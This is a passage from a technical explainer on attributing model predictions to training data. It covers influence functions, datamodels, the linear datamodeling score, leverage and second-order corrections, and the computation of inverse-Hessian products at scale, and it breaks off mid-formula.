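# Influence functions and datamodels: attributing model predictions to training data, and what it costs

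## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to training data?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a trained model. It is based on a counterfactual, the difference between what the model produces and what it would have produced without some of its training examples. Researchers use these estimates to explain a model's mistakes, find mislabelled or poisoned data, choose data for the next model, and value data that others supplied. Two of the field's main tools are influence functions, which come from robust statistics, and datamodels, which date from 2022.

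A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function assigns the network's output on one example a number that is small when the output is right and large when it is wrong. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts from random parameters, then repeatedly draws a small batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly against the gradient. A training run is one complete pass through this procedure on a chosen dataset.

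### The output as a function of the data

Usually people think of a trained model as a function of its input. Attribution needs a different view, with the input held still and the training data as the thing that varies. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set this up as follows. Take a pool of n training examples and give example i a weight wᵢ, which multiplies that example's loss during training. A weight of 1 is ordinary training, a weight of 2 counts the example double, and a weight of 0 removes it. A dataset is then just a vector w of n weights. A learning algorithm A maps w to trained parameters, and A includes every choice apart from the data (architecture, learning rate, number of steps). A measurement φ maps the trained parameters to one number, say the loss on a particular test image. Put together, they give the model output function:

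f(w) = φ(A(w))

The test image in this example is the query, the input or output whose dependence on the training data we are studying. For a classifier, one might prefer to measure the correct-class margin instead of the loss. This margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

Fractional weights let us take a derivative with respect to an example's weight as it moves continuously from 1 (in the dataset) to 0 (out of it). If the example could only be in or out, the change would be a jump, and we could not take a derivative across it.

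For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 9 by minimising the weighted squared distance from θ to the data. Training sets θ to the weighted average, so if the measurement is θ itself, then f(w) = (1·w₁ + 2·w₂ + 9·w₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃). With all three weights at 1, the output is 4. This formula gives f for any w without retraining, but no such formula exists for a neural network, so each evaluation of f requires a training run.

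### Removing one example, removing several

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the output with the full training set minus the output after retraining without that example. In the toy model, dropping the 9 moves the output from 4 to 1.5, so its leave-one-out effect is 2.5. Dropping the 2 moves the output to 5 (an effect of −1), and dropping the 1 moves it to 5.5 (an effect of −1.5). A positive effect means that the example raised the output, which is desirable if the output is a margin and undesirable if it is a loss. Some authors subtract in the opposite order, so the same effect can have opposite signs in different papers.

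The group removal effect is the same quantity for a set R of examples removed together. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, write it as the expected value of f(S) − f(S without R), where S is the full training set and the expectation is over the randomness of training. Many practical questions concern groups, such as how a model would change without one supplier's data, or what is the smallest set of training images whose removal would make a classifier misclassify a given test image.

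Nearly all attribution methods are additive. They give each training example one score, τᵢ, and predict the effect of removing R as the sum of the scores in R. This greatly simplifies the problem, because n scores replace a function on every possible subset. It also makes some hard searches easy. For instance, the ten examples whose joint removal would lower the output most can be found by sorting the scores and taking the top ten. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, point out that some methods adopt additivity as an axiom, while influence functions are implicitly additive because they approximate the output as a linear function of the weights.

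But f needn't be additive. In the toy model, removing both the 1 and the 2 leaves only the 9, so the output rises from 4 to 9 and the group effect is −5. The two leave-one-out effects sum to −2.5, half the group effect. Near-duplicates are a more familiar case. If a training set contains two copies of the same photograph, removing either one may change almost nothing, because the other remains, while removing both changes a lot. The leave-one-out scores for the pair would then be close to zero, and so would their sum.

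(None of this obliges an additive method to use leave-one-out effects as its scores. One could instead choose the n scores that best predict what happens when, say, half the data goes missing, and those may be quite different numbers.)

### Why not simply retrain?

The definitions suggest training on every subset and looking up the answer, which is infeasible because a set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, that number has more than 15,000 digits.

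Removing one example at a time is more manageable, since there are only n such removals. For an open-source benchmark, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, made every single removal from a training set of 5,000 handwritten digits, training 5,000 leave-one-out models for a logistic regression and another 5,000 for a small neural network. This is feasible for models that train in seconds but infeasible for a large language model. Even for small networks, a second training run on the same data gives a different model, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. The difference between one run with an example and one run without it therefore combines the effect of the example with the effect of this randomness.

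Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the extent of this mixing in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They took 150 images of handwritten digits in three classes, retrained a two-layer network without each image in turn, and recorded the change in loss on 900 test images. They repeated this from ten random initialisations and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 samples with each image and 50 without. For every pair of training and test images, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. The p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for 500 CIFAR-10 images. When there is no effect, a well-calibrated test gives p-values that average 0.5.

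Most of the noise seems to come from the initialisation. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed it and varied only the batches, the average p-value fell to 0.025 on the digits, though only to 0.487 on CIFAR-10. They found few pairs with a consistent effect. The datasets are tiny and the networks mostly simple, so the exact figures won't carry over to other settings. The difficulty of detecting an effect probably will, since one example among a million has less effect than one among 150. A high p-value means that 50 samples were too few to detect an effect, not that the example has none.

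More repeats help, but slowly. If removing an example shifts the output by a tenth of the standard deviation between training runs, detecting that shift at two standard errors from zero takes about 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without it. Researchers can reduce this number by pairing runs, so that the run with the example and the run without it share a random seed and some of the noise cancels. Even with pairing, estimating the leave-one-out effects of just 50 examples with 50 seeds takes 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs, because each seed needs one run on the full data and 50 runs with an example missing.

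### The average model and the model at hand

Randomness in training also limits how well any attribution method can do, and the limit can be written down. Let g(w) be a method's prediction for the dataset w. Ilyas and Engstrom split its expected squared error, averaged over the randomness of training, into two terms:

E[(g(w) − f(w))²] = (g(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The identity follows from adding and subtracting E[f(w)] inside the square on the left. The cross term vanishes because the average deviation of f(w) from its mean is zero. This leaves a reducible error, the squared distance between the prediction and the average output, and an irreducible error, the variance of the output from run to run. The method affects only the reducible error. If the margin on some query averages 2.0 across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a method predicts 2.1, the reducible error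 is 0.01 and the irreducible error is 0.25. A perfect method would reduce the total from 0.26 to 0.25.

One response is to predict the average over many training runs instead of the result of a single run. Ilyas and colleagues say explicitly that datamodels describe the class of models a learning algorithm produces. To check a prediction for one subset, they train 100 models on that subset and average the outputs. Datamodels therefore estimate what would happen, on average, if somebody trained a new model on different data.

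A person auditing a model already in use may want to know what a certain example did to that particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom propose single-model attribution for this purpose. They fix the initialisation and the order of the data, which makes the learning algorithm deterministic, so the same data weights w always give the same parameters. The irreducible error is then zero, and every change in the output comes from a change in the data weights. In one sense this task is harder than attribution for the average model, because a perfect single-model method, averaged over many seeds, is also perfect for the average model, while a method that gets the average exactly right may still be wrong about every individual model. The choice between them depends on the use. Someone who plans to delete some data and retrain can use attribution for the average model, since the effects of the old seed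 don't matter.

Averaging over training runs can also hide some of an example's influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution over models and study how that distribution changes when an example is removed. In a small curve-fitting task, they found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary far more. A score based on averages would rank the second point as fairly unimportant.

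All of these definitions also assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) studies systems whose behaviour affects what data they receive next. In these systems, removing an early example may also change later ones, which a weight vector over a fixed pool cannot represent. The paper also keeps the target separate from the approximation used to estimate it, a useful rule from earlier work on attribution. A method that predicts leave-one-out effects badly may still estimate a different target reasonably well.

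### Scoring an attribution method

Given all this noise, how can anyone tell whether a set of scores is any good? A common habit is to look at the top-ranked examples and see if they resemble the query, but two pictures can look alike without one having much effect on how the model treats the other. Testing whether the scores find mislabelled examples is more objective, though the result then depends a good deal on that particular task. Park and colleagues proposed testing the counterfactual predictions themselves, on groups large enough to have a measurable effect. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score or LDS, is now a standard yardstick in the field. The procedure for one query is:

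1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query. These are the true outputs.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. These sums are the predicted outputs.
4. Rank the subsets by true output and again by predicted output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

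Averaging over many queries gives the score for the method. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Here is an invented case with five subsets:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | True rank | d² |
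|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 2.2 | 2.6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, and m(m² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 4)/120 = 0.8. The method swapped two neighbouring pairs and otherwise got the order right.

Its predictions are also too low for every subset, but this doesn't affect the LDS, which depends only on their order. A method could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still score 1. The score also depends on α. Predicting the effect of removing half the data is a different task from predicting the effect of removing 1 per cent, so LDS figures from papers that used different fractions aren't directly comparable.

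Adding the scores in step 3 causes a subtler limitation. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with six subsets, four with an output of 1 and two with an output of 0, where the additive prediction is the same for all six. The LDS is undefined because there is nothing to rank, even though the individual scores are exactly correct by their own definition. This can happen with four groups of examples, A to D, when the output is 1 only if the training set includes at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. By symmetry, every group should get the same score, so every pair of groups has the same sum, yet the pairs AB and CD give an output of 0 while the other four give 1. The LDS measures how useful additive scores are for prediction, but it doesn't capture how examples combine.

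The LDS takes less computation than exhaustive retraining, but it still requires training many models. Park and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 500. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trained a language model on each of 100 random subsets for each evaluation dataset. With a single run per subset, the retrained models' outputs depend partly on chance, so even a perfect prediction of the average output would score below 1. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) therefore retrains several times on each subset and averages the results, which multiplies the number of runs. The same retrained models can be reused for any number of queries and attribution methods, so Deng and colleagues publish theirs, 100 per benchmark setting.

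Influence functions and datamodels are two ways to predict f(w) without a new training run for every question. Influence functions use the derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight, evaluated at an already trained model. Datamodels use regression. Many models are trained on random subsets of the data, and a function, usually linear, is fit to predict the output from which examples were present.

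## How does an influence function estimate the effect of removing an example?

An influence function gives the rate at which a model's output would change if an example's weight in the training loss changed slightly. We estimate the effect of removing the example by assuming that the output keeps changing at that rate until the weight reaches zero. The calculation needs only the trained model, gradients, and the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters.

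Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can shift an estimate. In 1972 Louis Jaeckel described an "infinitesimal jackknife" in a Bell Laboratories memorandum. The ordinary jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn, and Jaeckel replaced each deletion with a tiny reduction in that observation's weight. Frank Hampel's influence curve, from 1974, gives the effect on an estimator of adding a little weight at any chosen point. Cook's distance, which Dennis Cook proposed in 1977, measures how far a regression's fitted values move when one observation is removed. The datasets in this early work were often tiny. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, mention one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. They applied the method to image classifiers and spam filters,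 and most later work on influence in machine learning builds on their paper.

### Deriving the formula

Write ℓⱼ(θ) for the loss on example j, and L(θ) for the sum of these losses over the training set. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise L, so the gradient is zero there: ∇L(θ̂) = 0. Now raise the weight of example i from 1 to 1 + ε. The minimum moves to a new place, θ̂(ε), where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

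∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ̂(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every small ε, so both sides can be differentiated with respect to ε. The first term gives ∇²L times dθ̂/dε. The second gives ∇ℓᵢ, plus a piece multiplied by ε that vanishes at ε = 0. Writing H for ∇²L(θ̂), the Hessian at the trained parameters, we have

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

That is the effect on the parameters. For the effect on a query with measurement φ, the chain rule multiplies by the gradient of φ:

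dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

This derivative is the influence function of example i on the query. Removing the example takes its weight from 1 to 0, which means ε = −1, so the predicted change in the output is

φ(without i) − φ(with i) ≈ +∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

From here on, "change" means the output after removal minus the output before. It is the leave-one-out effect with the sign reversed, so a positive change means that the output rises when the example goes. (Koh and Liang average the losses instead of summing them. Removal is then ε = −1/n, and the prediction is the same.)

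In the formula, the gradient ∇ℓᵢ tends to be large when the model fits the example badly, so examples with high loss tend to have more influence. The gradient ∇φ identifies the parameter directions that affect the query. H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because the parameters can move far in those directions without making the fit to the other examples much worse.

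The Hessian can change the sign of the estimated effect. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs class probabilities, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they dropped H⁻¹ from the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. This is an artefact of the pixel values, which are never negative, so the inner product of any two images is never negative either. With H⁻¹ restored, many of the 7s appeared harmful.

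For each query, one can compute the vector H⁻¹∇φ once, then score every training example by taking the inner product of that vector with the example's gradient. But inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of p³ operations for p parameters, so large networks need approximations.

The derivation rests on three assumptions. First, training must reach a unique minimum, since otherwise either ∇L(θ̂) isn't zero or the retrained model isn't well defined. Second, the Hessian must exist and be invertible. Both conditions hold if the loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat directions), as it is for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Neural networks generally violate them, and a common repair is damping, which adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted. Third, the change must be small enough for a straight-line extrapolation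 to work, as it usually is when removing one of 55,000 examples but not when removing one of three.

### A regression small enough to check by hand

Suppose we fit the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the loss on each point is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)². The gradient of each loss is x(θx − y) and its second derivative is x², so the Hessian of the total loss is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The best slope is the sum of the xy products divided by the sum of the x² values, 23/14, or about 1.643. The query φ is the slope itself, so ∇φ = 1.

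Without (3, 6), the other two points lie exactly on y = x, so the slope falls from 23/14 to 1, a change of −0.643. The influence estimate takes that point's gradient at the full fit, 3 × (3 × 23/14 − 6) = −45/14, and divides it by the Hessian, 14, to get −0.230. This has the correct sign but is little more than a third of the actual change.

| Point removed | Leverage | Influence estimate | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) | Change after refitting |
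|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.046 | +0.049 | +0.049 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.184 | +0.257 | +0.257 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −0.230 | −0.643 | −0.643 |

The error comes entirely from the Hessian. Removing (3, 6) also removes 9 of the 14 units of the loss's curvature, so the gradient should be divided by the remaining 5. A point's leverage is its share of the curvature, here 9/14. With several input variables, the leverage of point i is hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, where the rows of X are the inputs. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs. In linear regression, the exact change is the influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. Statisticians have known this since the 1970s, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Most Influential Subset Selection*.

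If (3, 6) has weight w, the slope is (5 + 18w)/(5 + 9w), and its derivative with respect to w is 45/(5 + 9w)². The derivative rises from 0.23 at full weight to 1.8 at zero weight, nearly eight times as much, because less curvature remains as w falls. The influence function uses the full-weight derivative for the entire removal, so its estimate is too small. Removing a point with low leverage, such as (1, 1), barely changes the curvature, so the estimate for that point is only 7 per cent too small.

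In an unpenalised regression, the leverages add up to the number of coefficients. With 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations, they average 0.01, and at that leverage the true effect of removing an example is only about 1% larger than the estimate. If there are only 125 observations, the average rises to 0.8, where the true effect is five times the estimate.

If every example has the same leverage, all the estimates shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. In the earlier toy model that averages the numbers 1, 2 and 9, each number has leverage 1/3, so each estimate is two thirds of the true change. When leverages differ, the ranking can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues give a small regression in which the point with the highest influence estimate is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most. The point whose removal changes it most has the highest leverage,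 so its estimate falls furthest short of the true change.

### How the estimates compared with retraining

Logistic regression has no exact correction of this kind, because its curvature depends on the parameters. Koh and Liang tested the plain estimate by retraining. They fitted a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to 55,000 handwritten digits and chose a test digit that the model got wrong. For each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on that digit's loss, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

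Their second test deliberately broke the assumptions. They trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the digits for 500,000 steps. It still hadn't converged, and its Hessian wasn't positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. After each removal, though, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting afresh. A new random start would have added noise and might have given a different answer. Basu, You and Feizi (2020) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that these experiments covered only the most influential individual examples. The test would therefore have missed any example that the formula wrongly scored near zero.

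Influence estimates can be inaccurate when the loss is not smooth. A support vector machine, for example, is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which consists of two straight pieces. The second derivative is zero on both, so the Hessian doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink where they meet. Koh and Liang found that the resulting estimates were considerably too large. When they computed influence with a slightly rounded hinge, keeping the original model's weights, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects measured by retraining.

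Koh and Liang also tested the method on mislabelled data. They flipped the spam labels on a random 10 per cent of 4,147 training emails. A simulated inspector then checked the emails in a set order and corrected any flipped labels. Koh and Liang ordered the emails by self-influence, ∇ℓᵢᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, the predicted rise in an email's own loss if it were left out of training. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, the inspector repaired the dataset with fewer checks using this order than using a random order or an order by training loss.

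The three-point regression suggests why self-influence might do better than training loss. The odd point, (3, 6), pulls the line so close to itself that its error is only 1.07, smaller than the error of 1.29 at (2, 2). Sorting by loss would therefore put (2, 2) first, while sorting by self-influence puts (3, 6) first, with 0.74 compared to 0.47 for (2, 2).

In another experiment, a model predicted hospital readmission from the records of 20,000 diabetic patients. The data included 24 children, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who weren't, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model began to misclassify children in the test set. The problem wasn't obvious from the coefficient for being a child, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were each 30 to 40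 times as influential as the next most influential example.

Influence functions can also predict the effect of altering an example instead of removing it, by subtracting the gradient of the old version and adding the gradient of the new one. Koh and Liang used this to attack an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish, in which they trained only the top layer. The classifier originally got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of those 591, they made an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images and retrained, which flipped the prediction 57 per cent of the time. When they altered ten training images per test image, they flipped all but one. Because the flips happened in retrained models, they are good evidence that the derivative points in a useful direction, at least when only the last layer is trained.

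### Removing groups

The estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. There is less reason to trust this sum than an estimate for one example, because the weights of many examples go to zero together. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested its accuracy in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They fitted penalised logistic regressions to five datasets with between 1,800 and 55,000 examples, and for each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data. To make the test harder, they built many of the groups from examples with similar features, similar gradients, or large influences of the same sign on a test point. They then removed each group in turn and retrained the model.

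The predicted effects were often badly wrong in size, but their order was similar to that of the actual effects. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every dataset and quantity measured. The predictions also tended to be too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test point.

Koh and colleagues also tested the method on naturally occurring groups, using a language dataset of 392,702 examples written by crowdworkers. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence on test performance. When they removed all 35,000 examples by the most prolific worker and retrained the model, overall test performance got worse.

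Why should the order survive when the sizes don't? Koh and colleagues split the error in two using the Newton step, an older approximation that Daryl Pregibon applied to logistic regression in 1981. For a removed group T it predicts a parameter change of

H₋ₜ⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), summing over the examples i in T

where H₋ₜ is the Hessian without the group's contribution, still evaluated at the old parameters. The influence estimate is the same expression with the full H. The difference between the two is therefore the part of the error that comes from removing curvature along with the data. What is left over comes from the curvature changing as the parameters move, and for squared error that part is zero. On most of the datasets, the Newton step came strikingly close to retraining, so most of the error in the influence estimate had the same cause as in the three-point regression.

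*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides each example's influence by one minus its leverage, then adds up the results for a group. For logistic regression, the leverage is hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability. The rescaling factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) is greater than 1 whenever an example contributes some curvature, which explains why the original influence estimates are too small. If the factors are similar across examples, they increase all the estimates by about the same proportion, which explains why the original estimates still correlate with the actual effects.

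If this explanation is right, the correlation depends on the data and isn't guaranteed. In experiments on images, text and audio, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of examples making up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training set. On every dataset, the rescaled estimates were closer to the results of retraining than the ordinary influence estimates were. On a task with cat and dog photographs, the ordinary estimates didn't even rank the groups correctly, but the rescaled ones remained accurate. Koh and colleagues had already built synthetic data in which the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. All of this evidence is for logistic regression, where rescaling adds almost no computation.

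How much accuracy the Newton step gains depends on the numbers of features and removed examples. In a later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work this out for logistic regression on n examples with d random Gaussian features, of which k examples are removed at random. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and with k and d both far below √n, the two quantities scale as

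- error of the Newton step: kd / n²
- gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate: (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n²

When the number of features d is much larger than the number of removed examples k, the second is about √(d/k) times the first. With 400 features and four removed examples, it is about ten times as large. But the Newton step is rarely practical at scale, because it inverts a new Hessian for every group of removed examples, while the influence function uses one inverse for all groups.

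### A second-order correction

A compromise is to keep one more term of the expansion. In the three-point regression, suppose that (1, 1) and (2, 2) both go. They supply s = 5/14 of the curvature, so the exact change is the summed influence estimate times 1/(1 − s), which equals 1 + s + s² + … The influence function keeps only the 1. A second-order estimate keeps 1 + s. With more parameters, s becomes a matrix that also records how the removed examples overlap with one another, and Hu and colleagues show that the same series holds for linear regression in general. Here are the estimates for the pair:

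| Method | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| Sum of the influence estimates | +0.230 |
| Sum of the exact single-point changes | +0.307 |
| Second-order estimate | +0.312 |
| Newton step | +0.357 |
| Refitting without both points | +0.357 |

The second row shows the result of the leverage correction, which is correct for removing each point alone but leaves out the interaction between them.

Basu and colleagues derived a second-order group influence function for general smooth losses, assuming that third derivatives are small. Their version also raises the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total constant, so its estimates differ somewhat from those of the simple series above. The second-order term requires one more product of the Hessian with a vector. They tested the method with logistic regression on handwritten digits. When they removed half the training set, its correlation with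 retraining was more than 55 per cent higher than that of the first-order estimate. The gain was slight for small random groups, as expected, because removing them barely moves the parameters. For coherent groups, the gain was at least 15 per cent at every size they tried. In a network with two hidden layers, neither version correlated significantly with retraining.

### Finding the most influential subset

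So far the group has been given in advance. Finding the k examples whose joint removal would change an output most is harder. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) address this problem for empirical economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. There, the output might be the estimated effect of a policy. If deleting a few households reverses the sign of that effect, the finding may not hold in a slightly different population. Trying every way to drop four observations from 400 would take over a billion refits, or 33 years at one second each. Broderick and colleagues instead compute each observation's influence on the estimate, sort the observations by influence, and take the top k.

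In a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, removing a single observation changed the sign of the average effect on household profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1 per cent of the sample changed the sign of the effect on some health outcomes. Other results held even after 5 or 10 per cent of the sample was removed. Results are fragile in this way when the effect is small compared with the noise in the data, even without outliers or a wrong model. A larger sample doesn't remove the fragility, and standard errors don't reveal it, because they shrink as the sample grows while this noise does not.

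Hu and colleagues prove that sorting by influence can miss the best subset even in linear regression. Uncorrected leverage is one reason, but correcting for it isn't enough, because examples interact. For example, suppose another line through the origin is fitted to eight points: two copies of (3, 16), two copies of (1, 11) and four copies of (1, 0.5). The slope is 120/24 = 5, and the aim is to lower it as far as possible by removing two points.

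| Points removed | Slope after refitting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| one (3, 16) | 4.80 | −0.20 |
| one (1, 11) | 4.74 | −0.26 |
| both (1, 11) | 4.45 | −0.55 |
| one of each | 4.36 | −0.64 |
| both (3, 16) | 4.00 | −1.00 |

A ranking by exact single-point changes puts the two copies of (1, 11) first, and removing them lowers the slope by 0.55. The correct pair is the two copies of (3, 16), whose removal lowers it by 1.00. As with the duplicated photograph earlier, removing one copy does little while the other remains. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. For c copies of a point with leverage h, removing all of them changes the slope by c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as removing one. Here c = 2 and h = 9/24, so the factor is 5, and it grows without limit as ch approaches 1. Clusters of similar examples behave in much the same way.

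Removing either of two examples alone may also raise the output, while removing both raises it less than removing just one of them does. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. A ranking that scores every example against the full dataset can't detect it.

An adaptive search removes the top example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. On the eight points, it would first remove one (1, 11) and then a (3, 16), which is the better choice after the refit, for a total reduction of 0.64. That is more than the simple ranking achieves but less than the best pair, because the first example removed isn't in the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that for pairs affected by cancellation, under their model of the data, the adaptive search succeeds as long as the single most influential example belongs to the best pair. In their experiments with linear regression, logistic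 regression and a small neural network, it found more influential subsets on average than the simple ranking at every size they tested, but it requires a refit after every removal.

Basu and colleagues searched for the subset with the largest second-order influence, which includes the interactions between pairs of examples. On synthetic data, their search found groups with higher influence than the first-order ranking did. But they measured that influence with the same second-order formula, so the comparison doesn't establish that removing those groups and retraining would have a larger effect.

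An imperfect search is still useful for checking a published finding. Broderick and colleagues rerun the analysis once without the observations the search selected. This measures the actual change from removing them, and the worst possible change from removing that many observations must be at least as large. If the sign of the effect flips, the finding depends on those few observations, however crude the search was. Otherwise, removing a different subset of the same size might still flip it.

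## How is influence computed for networks with billions of parameters?

The influence formula, ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, contains the inverse of the Hessian H, which has p² entries for a model with p parameters. With a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill four million terabytes at four bytes each, or half that if the matrix's symmetry is used. Inverting it takes on the order of p³ = 10²⁷ operations, or about 32,000 years on a processor that does 10¹⁵ a second.

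But each query needs only the vector H⁻¹∇φ, an inverse-Hessian-vector product, which takes up about as much memory as the model. Practical methods approximate it without building the Hessian, and the work falls into three jobs:

| Job | How often |
|---|---|
| Fit an approximation to the curvature | Once per model |
| Compute H⁻¹∇φ | Once per query |
| Compute ∇ℓᵢ and its inner product with H⁻¹∇φ | Once per training example, and again for each new query |

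For a large language model, the training gradients are now the most expensive part, because good shortcuts exist for the other two jobs.

### Solving for one vector at a time

We can multiply the Hessian by a vector v without computing the full Hessian. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, so gradients at two nearby points along v give a fair estimate. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product, as Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994. One way is to compute the gradient, take its inner product with v, and differentiate the result. For one training example, this takes time proportional to p, as an ordinary gradient does.

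Conjugate gradients is a standard method for computing t = H⁻¹v from Hessian-vector products. This t minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, because the gradient, Ht − v, is zero there. The method minimises the expression along one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. It reaches the exact answer after at most p steps and often gets close much sooner. But each step needs a product with the full Hessian, which requires a pass over all n training examples. Using a small random batch instead adds noise that the method handles badly.

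Koh and Liang therefore preferred an algorithm called LiSSA (linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm), which uses a geometric series. For a number a between 0 and 2, 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and the same is true of a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. With a step size α to bring the eigenvalues into range, the algorithm is

r₀ = v, then rⱼ = v + (I − αH)rⱼ₋₁

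and αrⱼ approaches H⁻¹v. Each step can use a fresh random batch to estimate H. The series converges if every eigenvalue of αH lies strictly between 0 and 2. For noisy batches, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give a stricter condition, that no eigenvalue exceeds 1 for any batch.

The steepest direction limits α, so the series converges slowly in flat directions. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and α = 1. The first term of the series is correct in the steep direction, but in the flat direction each further term removes only 0.1 per cent of the remaining error. There, 100 terms reach 9.5 per cent of the correct value, and reaching 99 per cent takes about 4,600.

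Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps on the 55,000 handwritten digits, using one example per step. The influence estimates were accurate even though this took only 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than one per training image. A single run was enough to identify the most influential images. But their model had only 7,840 parameters. In a large network, thousands of steps per query take a lot of compute, since each step takes at least as much as computing a gradient.

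### The Gauss–Newton matrix and damping

Both methods can fail if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, as it usually does for neural networks because training stops before reaching a minimum. In LiSSA with α = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.1 multiplies the error by 1.1 at every step.

The usual solution is to split the Hessian in two and keep one part. Let z be the network's outputs on an example and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. The Hessian of the loss on that example is

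Jᵀ(∇²ℓ with respect to z)J + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)∇²zₖ

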